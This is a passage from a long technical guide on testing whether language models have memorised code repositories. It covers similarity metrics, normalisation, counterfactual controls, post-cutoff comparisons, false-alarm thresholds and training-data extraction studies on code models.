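4. It reports the places where two programs have kept the same hashes.

Keeping only some of the hashes makes it practical to compare very large collections. The method still finds every shared run of at least w + k − 1 symbols and ignores any run shorter than k. With k = 5 and w = 4, for example, it finds every shared run of eight symbols or more. MOSS also ignores starting code that the teacher supplies and code that too many students share. Both options suit recall tests, where the prompt corresponds to the starting code and boilerplate corresponds to the code that students share.

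JPlag first converts each program into a short list of structural elements, such as "method begins", "assignment" or "return". It then applies greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of elements that the two programs share, marks it as used, and repeats the search until no run above a minimum length is left. The score is

similarity = 2 × elements in the matching runs / (elements in the output + elements in the original)

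The runs can be in any order, so a model that writes a file's functions in a different sequence loses little of its score. JPlag discards names and constants in the conversion, so the original, A and B all become the same list, which is too short to reach any sensible minimum length. JPlag is useful for finding a long file that a model has reproduced with changed names, but it cannot distinguish a recalled function from one with the same structure and different details.

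### Normalising the code first

Normalising means removing differences that should not count before comparing two texts. Clone detection researchers sort copies into four types by how much has changed. Meeus and colleagues summarise these as code that differs only in whitespace and comments, code with renamed identifiers, code with modified statements, and code that does the same thing with different syntax. Normalisation deals with the first two. Detecting the fourth requires running the code, because code with a low BLEU score can still behave like the original. For example, the model's version of the function with hard-coded values for cities behaved much like the original but had a BLEU score of 0.26.

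Removing extra whitespace is safe in most languages but not in Python, where indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a condition. Spaces inside strings can matter too. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, provides a good model for comparing text. It checks for an exact match first, then undoes reversible encodings such as line numbers, and only then collapses whitespace. It skips this last step for any text that contains quotes, backslashes, tabs or line breaks. Testers who do the same can also report how many matches needed each step.

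The tester should remove comments before scoring the code, so that the score doesn't depend on whether the model wrote any. The tester should then score the comments on their own, because a correctly recalled comment is some of the best evidence of memorisation.

Replacing each parameter and local variable with a standard label, such as `v1` for the first and `v2` for the second, turns A into an exact match. It would probably also have exposed the French version of the Quake function that passed Copilot's filter. This step discards unusual variable names as evidence, so it is better to give the score both with and without it. Constants and strings should stay as they are. Replacing every number with a label would make B an exact match too, removing the only thing that distinguishes the two outputs.

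### Leaving out what the prompt supplied

If the tester gives the model the function's signature, six of the 19 tokens in `retry_delay` are a copy of the prompt. Scoring only the return line, which has 13 tokens, changes the results:

| Measure | A, whole function | B, whole function | A, return line | B, return line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest common run, in tokens | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Five-token overlap | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
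| Edit similarity, in tokens | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Edit similarity, in characters | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A now has more than twice B's five-token overlap, and only A passes the BLEU threshold. Edit similarity in characters still puts B first.

The prompt can also contain text close to the missing code. Pappu and colleagues tested how much a small Gemini model retained of the code it saw at different stages of training, giving it the code before and after each missing piece. In one example, the missing line loaded a private key, and the prompt contained the same line for a public key. A model could get it almost right by copying that line and changing one word. They dropped every example where some part of the prompt was too similar to the target, with a normalised edit distance below 0.5.

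A plain-language description also supplies vocabulary. In *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrote real repositories from specifications of their behaviour, without seeing the source code. For the median rewrite, 53% of the token similarity to the source came from tokens that were already in the specification. The share was 40% when the agent rewrote Python in Python and 67% when it translated Python into JavaScript, where little other vocabulary survives. A tester who describes a function before asking for it should likewise leave the description's words out of the score.

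### Weighting tokens by how hard they are to guess

Even on the return line, `return` counts as much as `0.13`. One solution is to weight each token by its surprisal, which is high if a model that has not seen the repository would find the token unlikely:

weight of a token = −log₂(probability that the reference model gives it)

weighted score = weights of the tokens recovered / weights of all tokens

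Suppose a reference model gives each of the ten ordinary tokens on the return line a probability of 1/2, for a weight of 1, and gives the constants 30, 0.7 and 0.13 probabilities of 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, for weights of 4, 6 and 8. The line's total weight is 28. A recovers everything except the name `attempt` and scores 27/28, or 0.96. B recovers only the ordinary tokens and scores 10/28, or 0.36. The probabilities are invented, but any reasonable reference model would make the gap wide, because the tokens B misses are the ones that are hard to guess.

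The reference model must not have memorised the repository, or it would give the constants high probabilities and therefore low weights. A small model trained on other code is the safest choice. Wu and colleagues used one for the same reason when judging how predictable a word was.

If no suitable model is available, the tester can count how often a passage occurs in other code. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counted how often long passages copied by models occurred in the models' searchable training data. When the open model Comma wrote without a prompt to steer it, the first 50 tokens occurred at least a hundred times in the training data for 40% of the passages, and only once for 18%. However, half of the passages occurred only once as a whole. A file that starts with a common licence notice and continues with unique code fits this pattern, so the tester should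 check how rare the entire match is, not only its beginning.

### Comments, boilerplate and generated code

Docstrings and boilerplate can dominate a score without being good evidence that the model has memorised the repository. If a function has an 80-token docstring and a 20-token body, a model that learned the docstring from the project's published documentation could reproduce it, generate a different body and still match 80% of the tokens. A model that reproduced the body perfectly but left out the docstring would match only 20%. Such text partly explains why 67% of the functions that Meeus and colleagues flagged by textual similarity did not behave like the originals.

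Text can also be easy to reproduce because it repeats or follows an obvious pattern. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists predictable passages that a model completed perfectly, including repeated "lorem ipsum" and a series of consecutive dates. In code, the equivalents are licence headers, lists of imports and long tables of numbers in order. If a project has the same licence header at the top of 500 files, the model has 500 chances to match it, so the tester should remove the header before scoring or count it once.

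Generated code is a larger problem because there can be so much of it. Some tools write whole source files from a short description of a data format, and a model that knows the tool can produce much of the same text without having memorised the files. Such files often start with a "do not edit" comment, which makes them easy to find and exclude. Repositories also contain copies of other projects. Django, for example, includes the JavaScript library jQuery, and a model that can recite jQuery almost certainly learned it elsewhere.

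### Choosing a minimum length

A minimum length guards against chance matches. *Extracting books from production language models* requires a match to be near-verbatim and long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation, although this will miss some real cases. There is no agreed minimum for code. Pappu and colleagues excluded targets of fewer than 10 tokens, *E2E-SWE* counts runs of 12, *ReproBAIT* requires 25 and Carlini and colleagues used 50. Meeus and colleagues instead limited function length, testing only bodies of 10 to 50 lines.

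Ten tokens is a short match for code. *ParEVO* (2026), a system for writing programs that run on many processors at once, checked its training data against its test problems for shared runs of 10 and 15 tokens. The overlap was below 0.6%, and the researchers found only syntactic boilerplate in the matches.

A longer minimum match length works well for ordinary code. If a model with no memory of the code guesses each token correctly with probability 0.9, raising the minimum from 25 tokens to 50 cuts the chance of a match by luck from about 7% to 0.5%. For boilerplate with a probability of 0.99 per token, the chance only falls from 78% to 61%, so the tester has to remove boilerplate or give it less weight.

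To set the minimum for a particular test, the tester can compare the target repository with independently written projects of the same kind and language, and record the longest run each function shares with any of them. A sensible minimum is one that only about 1% of functions exceed by accident. The tester should normalise the code before making this comparison, because replacing names makes accidental runs longer. The tester should also state how many functions the minimum excludes, which could be most of them in a project with many small functions.

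### Reporting results for a whole repository

A single total for a repository can hide a few fully recalled files. In a repository of 200 files with 500 tokens each, a model that writes out four files perfectly and nothing else recovers 2% of the tokens. A second model that gets ten tokens right in every file, perhaps the first import lines, also recovers 2%. Only the first model has clearly memorised something. Averaging the per-file scores doesn't help, because it also gives 2% for both models.

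Averages over tasks or attempts can also hide a high overlap in a single case. In *E2E-SWE*, Kimi K3's overlap with the original exceeded 50% on only four of 186 tasks, but one of these reached 94.52%. Even complete copies of all four repositories would add only about two points to an average over all the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never exceeded 14.35%. In *ReproBAIT*, the 6.3% average for Claude Opus 5 covers three attempts, so it could come from one attempt at 19% and two at zero.

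*E2E-SWE* avoids the problem by giving each model's highest result and the number of tasks above 50% and 75%. Wu and colleagues similarly apply BenchChecker to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, and count those with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 29, and GPT-4o had 68. Another 290 had a p-value of 1, which the formula gives when the model gets no questions right. A pooled success rate would not have shown that either group existed.

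A recall test of one repository can report how many of the tested files and functions score above a few fixed thresholds, along with the names of the best-recalled files and the longest exact run in each. Readers can then check whether those files are distinctive or are copies of common code such as jQuery. They also need to know the tokeniser, the divisor, the normalising steps and the minimum length, because each of these can change the score for the same model output. Publishing the raw outputs, where licences allow, lets others rescore them with a different measure.

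## Telling memory from reconstruction

A skilled model that has never seen a repository will still guess many of its names and write code that resembles it, and it guesses better as models improve. Claude 4 Opus's overlap on the fresh issues used by Liang and colleagues, for example, would have looked suspicious for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tester therefore needs to know how much of a score the same model would have achieved without the repository:

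contribution of memory = score of the model − score of the same model without exposure

Nobody outside the developer can measure the last term for a commercial model, because there is no version of the model trained on everything except the repository. Controls estimate that term from something else, such as different code, a different model or a different wording of the question.

### Counterfactual memorisation

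Researchers who train their own models can measure both terms. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

S is a random subset of the training data that contains x, and S′ is a random subset that does not. A(S) is the model that the training algorithm A produces from S, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. M measures how well a model does on x, here as the share of tokens in x that it predicts correctly given the tokens before each one. If models trained on a 40-token function correctly predict 38 of its tokens on average, and models not trained on it predict 30, the function scores 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

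Researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia), giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document in that collection. Random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document if they compared only two models, one trained with it and one without. When the researchers ranked documents using separate groups of models, the rankings agreed closely only once each group had about 96 models.

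Documents with more near-copies tend to score lower (correlation −0.39). The measure is meant to leave out common text, but this means it can miss memorised code that has been widely copied. If a developer removed one copy of the Quake function from the training data, the model would still learn it from the others, so that copy would score close to zero even if the model could reproduce the function perfectly. For a test of a whole repository, x has to include every fork and every pasted copy. The study did not cover code, and its models had only about 112 million weights, far fewer than current models.

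### One control model

The strict definition calls for a new control model for every example. To reduce the computation, Pappu and colleagues used one fixed control, trained on none of the test examples, in their study of code-completion models tuned with human feedback. They split each training example into a prompt and a target, then gave the prompt to the control and to the model that had trained on the example, using greedy decoding. They counted the example as memorised if the trained model's output was within a normalised edit distance of 0.1 of the target and the control's was not.

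The prompt `range(10` shows why code needs a control. The natural continuation is a closing bracket, and a model that writes it may have memorised the example or may just know Python. The control model writes the bracket too, so the example does not count as evidence of memorisation.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether a model had memorised 3,562 Python examples that another model had written, using one randomly chosen line of each as the target. When they trained the model directly on the examples, it memorised 17.6%. When they instead used the examples only to train a reward model, which learns to score answers the way people do, and then trained the main model to produce high-scoring answers, it memorised 0.9%. A score carries very little information about the text it was given to. A company could therefore train a reward model on someone's code, and a recall test of the finished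 product would find almost none of it.

The approximate definition uses a hard cutoff, so an example counts if the two distances are 0.09 and 0.11, although such a small difference could come from chance. With a single control, the tester also can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs.

Testers of large models have to use a control that already exists. The closest is an earlier checkpoint, a version of the same model saved before it trained on the code. Meeus and colleagues used one in their study of functional memorisation. The comparison assumes that the code is the only relevant difference between the two versions, but the later version has usually trained on much else and may program better, and the earlier one may already have seen a copy of the code. The tester can correct for the gain in skill by also testing both versions on code that neither has seen. Suppose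 the later version reproduces 12% of the target functions and the earlier one 7%, while on the unseen code they reproduce 5% and 4%. General skill then accounts for about one point of the five-point difference.

A model from another developer is a weaker control. If its training cutoff precedes the repository's first commit, it cannot have trained on the repository, but it is probably older and worse at guessing than the model being tested, so the comparison would overstate how much of the tested model's score comes from memory. If it is equally recent, nobody outside its developer knows whether its training data included the repository.

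### Repositories newer than the model

The control that most testers can use is a set of repositories created after the model's training cutoff, as in the Latentforce comparison of Rust tools. The tester uses the model's success rate on these to estimate how often it would guess correctly on the older target repository. This works only if the new repositories are as easy to guess as the target would be for a model that had never seen it.

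Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a control can never support a reliable false-alarm rate. One of their objections is that newer data differ from older data in ways unrelated to training. They illustrate it with a comparison of documents from before 2017 and documents from 2023 onwards, which report different events. New repositories can differ from an old target in several ways, and these push the result in different directions:

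- **Size.** A young project usually has fewer files, so its paths are easier to guess. The control then overstates the guessing rate and hides some memory.
- **Style.** New code may use library versions and language features that the model does not know, which makes it harder to guess. But programmers now write much of their code with language models, and a model may find that code easier to predict than the work of people.
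- **Fame.** Other projects imitate a famous one, and tutorials repeat its names. A model could guess many of Django's names from the code of Django's users, without having trained on Django itself. A new project has no such following, so the control understates how much the model could have known from elsewhere.

Comparing the target with controls can also mislead even if the controls are typical of all code, because the tester has only one model, and it may behave unusually on the target. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example in which a model that has not trained on a document still predicts it well in half of training runs, but never predicts any control document well. The tester would estimate a false-alarm rate of zero from the controls, but the true rate for that document is 50%. A repository whose naming habits happen to match the model's could cause the same error.

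A repository published shortly after the model's stated cutoff may also have been in its training data, because the developer may have trained the model further on newer material, including users' coding sessions. A new repository can also contain old code, which caused most of the false alarms when Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker. The tester can choose control code published several months after the cutoff and search for it in older public repositories.

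It helps to match the controls to the target by language, purpose and number of files. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept that careful selection reduces the difference between old and new data, but they argue that the resulting test has little power. Their objections matter most when someone has to prove in court that a developer used particular data. Post-cutoff repositories are still useful for estimating roughly how well a model guesses, especially if the target scores far above all of them. A target that scores slightly above their average could do so because of its size or fame.

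### Later code from the same repository

Code that a project added after the cutoff has the same authors, conventions and fame as its older code, so using it as a control avoids most of the problems with new repositories. Liang and colleagues used fresh issues this way in their tests, and Cuadron and Gupta also matched their comparisons within repositories.

The comparison assumes that new code is as easy to guess as old code, but new code may be easier for a model that has memorised the older code. If a project has ten similar database drivers and adds an eleventh, a model that has memorised the ten can write most of the new one. Part of the control score then comes from memory of the older code, so the comparison understates how much the model has memorised. But mature projects often add specialised features, which may be harder to guess than the core code in the first version.

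A version history can also show old code as new when developers move functions between files or rename folders. The tester should search the last commit before the cutoff for each control function and drop any that already existed there under another name or path.

Another possible control is code that the owner wrote but never published, such as a rejected draft of a module. Zhang, Das and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts of news articles and books in this way, and their objection applies equally to code. People quote and discuss published texts, and a model trained on what they write may do better on the published version than on the draft, even if its training data never included the original. For a repository, forum answers and tutorials would have this effect on the public functions, but much less on the internal ones.

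### The public description without the name

A tester can estimate how much a model can guess from a project's purpose by asking each question twice, once with the project's name and once with only its public description. For example, the tester might ask which file sets the colours in "a Python library that draws statistical charts". If the model does equally well with and without the name, the name is not helping it recall anything specific to that project, and its correct answers are probably guesses.

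The description used in the control must not identify the project or contain the answers. A README, the introductory page of a repository, often lists commands, folders and class names, so the tester has to edit it first. A famous project may be recognisable however the tester describes it. For example, few web frameworks fit a detailed description of Django. A model that recognises the project can use its memory in the control as well, and the comparison would then show no difference even if the model had memorised a great deal. The tester can check for this by asking the model which project the description refers to. The control works best for projects that have a common purpose and many alternatives.

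Since both versions use the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose the model gets eight questions right only with the name, and one right only with the description. If the name made no difference, each of these nine would be equally likely to favour the name or the description, and the chance of eight or more favouring the name would be 10 in 512, or about 2%. Questions the model gets right both ways don't count as evidence for memory.

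### Altered versions

A model that relies on stored text may fail when the tester changes the task slightly, while a model that can work out the answer should adapt. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested this idea on eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. They changed each input in steps small enough that a person would give the same answer, and collected three answers from the model at each step. They defined a model's sensitivity on an item as the largest drop in performance from one step to the next.

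StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers included in its training data. This is expected if sensitivity reflects memory. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that researchers often suspect leaked into training, sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which contains fixes for security flaws, it stayed below 0.1.

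Djiré and colleagues conclude that fears about these two benchmarks may be exaggerated, but their evidence for this is weak. Low sensitivity could mean that the model did so badly on the original input that it had little performance left to lose, or that it had seen an item in so many slightly different copies that small changes no longer matter. High sensitivity is ambiguous too. As the paper acknowledges, a model may fail on the altered input because it never learned the skill the problem requires.

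#### Changing what the code should do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed the meaning of the task and kept its appearance. GPT-5 altered one piece of logic in the reference solution, such as a limit or the order of two operations, and then rewrote the task description to fit. Programmers checked that the descriptions matched the new code. The researchers did this for 378 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP+ and 1,140 harder ones from BigCodeBench. They looked for models that solve the original and then, on the altered task, write something close to the old solution and fail. Their index multiplies two numbers:

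index = similarity of the new answers to the old solutions × relative drop in accuracy

For Llama-3.1-70B on BigCodeBench, the average similarity was 0.24. Accuracy fell by 37% of its original value, so the index was 0.088.

Any rewriting might confuse a model, so the researchers also had the original descriptions reworded without changing their meaning. Among the models that solved enough of the original tasks, rewording lowered accuracy on BigCodeBench by 5.4% on average, while changing the logic lowered it by 45.9%. On MBPP+, the drops were 0% and 11.8%. The change in wording therefore explains little of the drop. Changes in difficulty don't explain much of it either, because the reviewers judged 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites as difficult as the originals and split the rest almost evenly between harder and easier.

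Even so, the researchers acknowledge that the index does not measure exposure. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B further on some of the BigCodeBench tasks and computed the index on others that they had held back. Accuracy on the held-back tasks rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%, but the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The model could not have memorised the solutions to those tasks from the extra training, so it had probably become more likely to reuse familiar patterns. When the extra training instead rewarded the model for code that passed the tests, accuracy rose to 26.8% and the index barely changed, at 0.08.

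In a recall test, the specific wrong details a model writes are more useful than how far its accuracy falls. The invented function `retry_delay` adds 0.13 to its result. If the tester asks for a version that adds 0.5 and the model still writes 0.13, it can hardly have got that number by reasoning about the request. If the model instead writes a common pattern, such as a cap of 60 seconds, this only shows that it prefers common code. The altered repositories of Chen and colleagues were made for a different purpose, to measure how much familiar names help an agent that can read the files.

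### Text that a model can complete without memorising it

The tester should leave licences and other boilerplate out of the score. They were common among the texts that the open model OLMo-2-1B could complete word for word in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models can complete even after researchers have filtered matching text from the training data. One is a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model can produce the rest of the list from facts it has learned and the format in the prompt. A repository's table of web status codes, in which 404 means "not found", would be a similar case.

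Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a way to filter out such common text without training another model. For a prefix p and the suffix s that follows it, they require both of the following:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be likely enough to produce the suffix after its own prefix. The second requires the suffix to be much more likely there than after other prefixes. The estimate of P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after 5,000 unrelated prefixes from the training data. If a suffix has a probability of 0.2 after its own prefix and 0.1 after random ones, the ratio is 2 and the suffix is just common. If its probability after random prefixes is 0.00001, the ratio is 20,000.

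With the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under older definitions failed this test. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. In a small experiment on 50 sequences, the measure also correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (0.71).

For code, the ratio filters out generic endings such as `return None` but not code that a model can infer from the prompt. In the Astropy function `_cstack`, a model can work out the line for the right matrix from the lines for the left one. The model would rarely write that line after an unrelated prefix, so the ratio would be large even if the model had never seen Astropy. The method also needs token probabilities, and Tiwari and colleagues have not adapted it to chat models, whose further training changes what counts as a typical prefix.

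#### Guessing and recalling

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) address suffixes that can be predicted from their prefixes. For Pythia models of three sizes, they collected training passages for which the model, given 32 tokens, writes exactly the next 32. An older scheme sorted such passages into three groups: those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a counting or repeating pattern, and the rest, which the model had apparently memorised from very few copies.

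The researchers tested whether these groups correspond to different processes inside the model. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into the groups using the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They did the same for 53 other schemes and scored each scheme by the F1 score of its worst group. The F1 score combines the share of a group's passages that the network finds with the share of its labels for that group that are right. The older scheme scored 64.7%. The best scheme scored 89.0% and has only two groups of memorised passages. A passage is a "guess" if it continues a pattern or if at least half of the suffix overlaps with the prefix, measured either by the longest sequence of tokens they share in the same order or by shared runs of three tokens. Every other memorised passage is a "recall".

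Some of the gain comes from the new scheme having fewer groups, which are easier to tell apart. On a scale where 0 is random sorting and 100% is perfect sorting, the new scheme still scores much higher than the old one, at 83.6% against about 53%. But the guess group consists largely of repeated text, which leaves visible diagonal lines in the attention weights, so it isn't surprising that a network can find that group.

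One example is a passage from a build file in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The passage lists libraries whose paths differ only in the last folder. It has five copies in the training data, so the old scheme would classify it as an unusual case of memorisation. The new scheme classifies it as a guess because most of each line already appears in the prefix.

A tester can apply the overlap rule to any prompt and answer without access to the model. They should count separately any answer that shares half its tokens with the prompt. The remaining answers are not all specific to one repository, because the recall group also contains licences and other common text that does not resemble its prefix. The two methods therefore remove different things, so a tester needs some version of each.

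### The order of interchangeable items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a control that needs no other code or model. The questions in a benchmark often have no natural order. A model that has never seen the published file should assign its order no more probability than any other, whereas training on the file makes that order more probable.

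In the simplest version of the test, the tester computes the probability of the file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, the researchers split the file into 50 groups and shuffled the items within each. For each group, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

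The test was tried on a model with 1.4 billion weights, after ten benchmark files had each been inserted into its training data between one and 100 times. It detected none of the three files that occurred once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the seven files that occurred ten times or more, every p-value was below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at about four copies. A popular repository with many forks would easily exceed that number, but an obscure one might not.

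The method depends on the items being interchangeable, and few things in a repository are. Programmers put names in alphabetical order, place public functions before their helpers, and add new methods at the end of a class. A model that has learned these habits will favour the original order of a file it has never seen. Even in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on them.

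Independent test cases and entries in an unsorted list are better candidates for this test. Five such items have 120 possible orders, and if the model gives the original order the highest probability, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.8%. The tester should run the same test on similar lists from newer repositories to see whether ordinary coding habits produce the same result. The test requires access to token probabilities. A positive result is evidence only of exposure, because a model can favour the original order of a list without being able to write the list out.

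### Thresholds and false alarms

After using a control to estimate the guessing rate, the tester has to decide how many correct answers are too many for luck. Suppose a model that has never seen a repository gets each of 20 distinctive items right 5% of the time. The formula Wu and colleagues use in BenchChecker gives a 1.6% chance of four or more correct answers. For a single repository, four correct answers would be fairly good evidence of memory. But if the tester uses that threshold to screen 25 repositories the model has never seen, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.4 (25 × 0.016), and there is a 33% chance of at least one.

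The Bonferroni correction, a common one, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 25 repositories, the 5% level becomes 0.2%. Five hits have a probability of 0.26%, just above this threshold, so the tester would need six. Different prompts and scoring rules count as further tests if the tester would report a success on any of them. Oren and colleagues ran nearly 40 comparisons of public models with benchmarks and found one p-value of 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which they warn is at the boundary of significance after a correction.

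These calculations assume that the guessing rate is right and the same for every repository. The table gives the expected number of false alarms among 25 unseen repositories under three assumptions. In the last column, one repository in ten is easy, with a rate of 25% per item, and the others have a rate of 2.8%, so the average is still 5%.

| Hits required out of 20 | Rate of 5% everywhere | Rate of 10% everywhere | A few easy repositories, average 5% |
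|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If a newer model guesses 10% of items correctly and the tester keeps the threshold from an older one, false alarms become eight times as frequent. The last column shows why items from one repository are not independent. A model that guesses one name in a project correctly has probably recognised the project's conventions, or the template its developers started from, and will guess other names too. Correct guesses therefore cluster, and a stricter threshold helps much less than the formula predicts because an easy repository often meets a threshold of six hits as well.

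The tester can avoid the formula by treating each control repository as a single observation. The steps are to put the same kind of questions to every control, count the hits in each, and see how many controls do at least as well as the target:

p = (controls with at least as many hits + 1) / (controls + 1)

If two of 99 controls have four or more hits, a target with four hits has a p-value of 3%. Clusters within a repository no longer matter, because they affect the controls in the same way. However, small p-values require many controls. With 99, the lowest possible p-value is 1%, and reaching the 0.2% needed when testing 25 repositories takes 499.

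Even if none of N controls causes a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. BenchChecker flagged none of the 100 new Python repositories in its main test, so its false-alarm rate on such repositories could be up to 3%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) recommend judging tests for training data by how many true cases they detect at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier methods did poorly by this standard. Confirming a rate of 0.1% with controls alone would take about 3,000 repositories with no false alarms.

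All of this depends on the target being comparable to the controls, so the objections of Zhang, Das and colleagues apply here again. A tester usually picks the target for a reason, often because it is well known, so it is not a random member of the control group and the p-value is only an estimate. The same researchers accept long verbatim output as sound evidence, because a model would have a negligible chance of producing it without training on the text, so a tester who obtains several hundred tokens of distinctive code hardly needs a threshold.

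One method has a guaranteed maximum false-alarm rate, but the owner has to prepare it before publishing the code. The owner draws a string at random from a large set of candidates and puts it in the repository. Later, the tester ranks all the candidates by the probability that the model gives them. If the model never trained on the string, its rank is random, and the chance that it is among the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. If the tester counts a place in the top ten of 10,000 as evidence of training, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, without any control repositories.

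However, a model would probably not memorise a string that appears only once. Dentan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models memorised random strings only after at least a few dozen copies. The repository's owner would therefore have to repeat the string in many files or rely on forks to copy it. Because forks contain the same string, a high rank is evidence that the model trained on the repository or one of its copies, but does not show which.

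## What recall tests miss

Controls keep a tester from mistaking a good guess for memory, but they don't prevent the opposite error, in which a model fails the test even though it was trained on the repository and may have stored much of it. To measure how often this happens, researchers use models whose training data are public. They take passages from that data and count how many the model can reproduce.

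OLMo 2 32B, an open model, could reproduce very few. Cooper and colleagues gave it 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data, and it wrote the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of them. For comparable passages from after its cutoff, the rate was at most about 0.04%. The weight of a single failure as evidence follows from these rates:

weight of a miss = P(no match if the text was in training) / P(no match if it was not)

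Here a failed passage multiplies the odds that the model trained on it by 0.9926 / 0.9996, or 0.993, which lowers them by only 0.7%. A tester who tried 100 passages from this model's training data would have a 48% chance of finding no match.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives earlier estimates for other models as 0.1 to 10% of training sequences and notes that these are averages for particular models and extraction methods. A single repository can be far above or below the average.

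### Extraction from code models

Two studies from 2023 produced much higher figures for code, but neither figure is the share of ordinary training code that a model can reproduce. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) generated 20,000 outputs from an empty prompt with CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion weights trained on about 5 million files. A clone detector found 40,125 different runs of six or more lines that also occurred in the training files, and about 57% of the outputs contained at least one.

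The 57% is a share of what the model wrote. The 20,000 outputs contain at most about 10 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 50 GB of training code, so they could not have covered much of it even if CodeParrot had copied every word. With 10 million outputs, the researchers found over 8 million different runs, although each new batch added fewer. Free writing also favours common text. Of 381 runs that the researchers sorted by hand, 216 contained licence or copyright notices. A tester can't steer this method towards a particular repository.

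For *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens it wrote correctly. They then gave a range of models only the second 50 tokens of each prompt. The best model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, completed 47% of the passages. That figure applies only to passages that a similar model had already completed from a longer prompt.

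The study is more useful for showing that a recall test can miss text a model is able to output. CodeGen-2B-Mono reproduced all 1,000 endings with the longer prompt but only 30% with one half as long. For 40% of the passages, all 13 models compared, including CodeGen-2B-Mono, failed with the shorter prompt.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, repeated the experiment on StarCoder2, a family of open models. They used 1,000 Java passages that occur more than three times in the models' published training data. Given 250 tokens from a passage, the largest model, with 15 billion weights, reproduced the next 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases.

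The researchers had no control for passages that a model could complete without having seen them, but another part of their study suggests one would have mattered. They collected new Java files and filtered out near-copies of an earlier version of the training data. Before any training on these files, the StarCoder2 models could already complete 25 to 30% of the passages that recurred most often in them. Either some copies had slipped through the filter or Java's fixed phrasing made the endings predictable. Part of the 54.9% could have the same explanation.

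### What raises the share

Repetition has the largest effect. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the StarCoder2 models on 20,000 of the new files for three passes, then gave the models 100 tokens of each passage. The table shows the share of endings that the smallest and largest models reproduced exactly before and after fine-tuning.

| Copies in the new files | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 15B model, before | 15B model, after |
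|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The 15B model reproduced fewer than one in ten of the passages that had only one copy in the training data, even though each went through training three times. Most functions in an obscure repository probably exist in only one or two places, so a recall test of such a repository will usually find little even if the model trained on all of it. Repetition matters in ordinary training too. For the runs of code that CodeParrot recited, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between how often a run occurred in the training data and how often the model wrote it.

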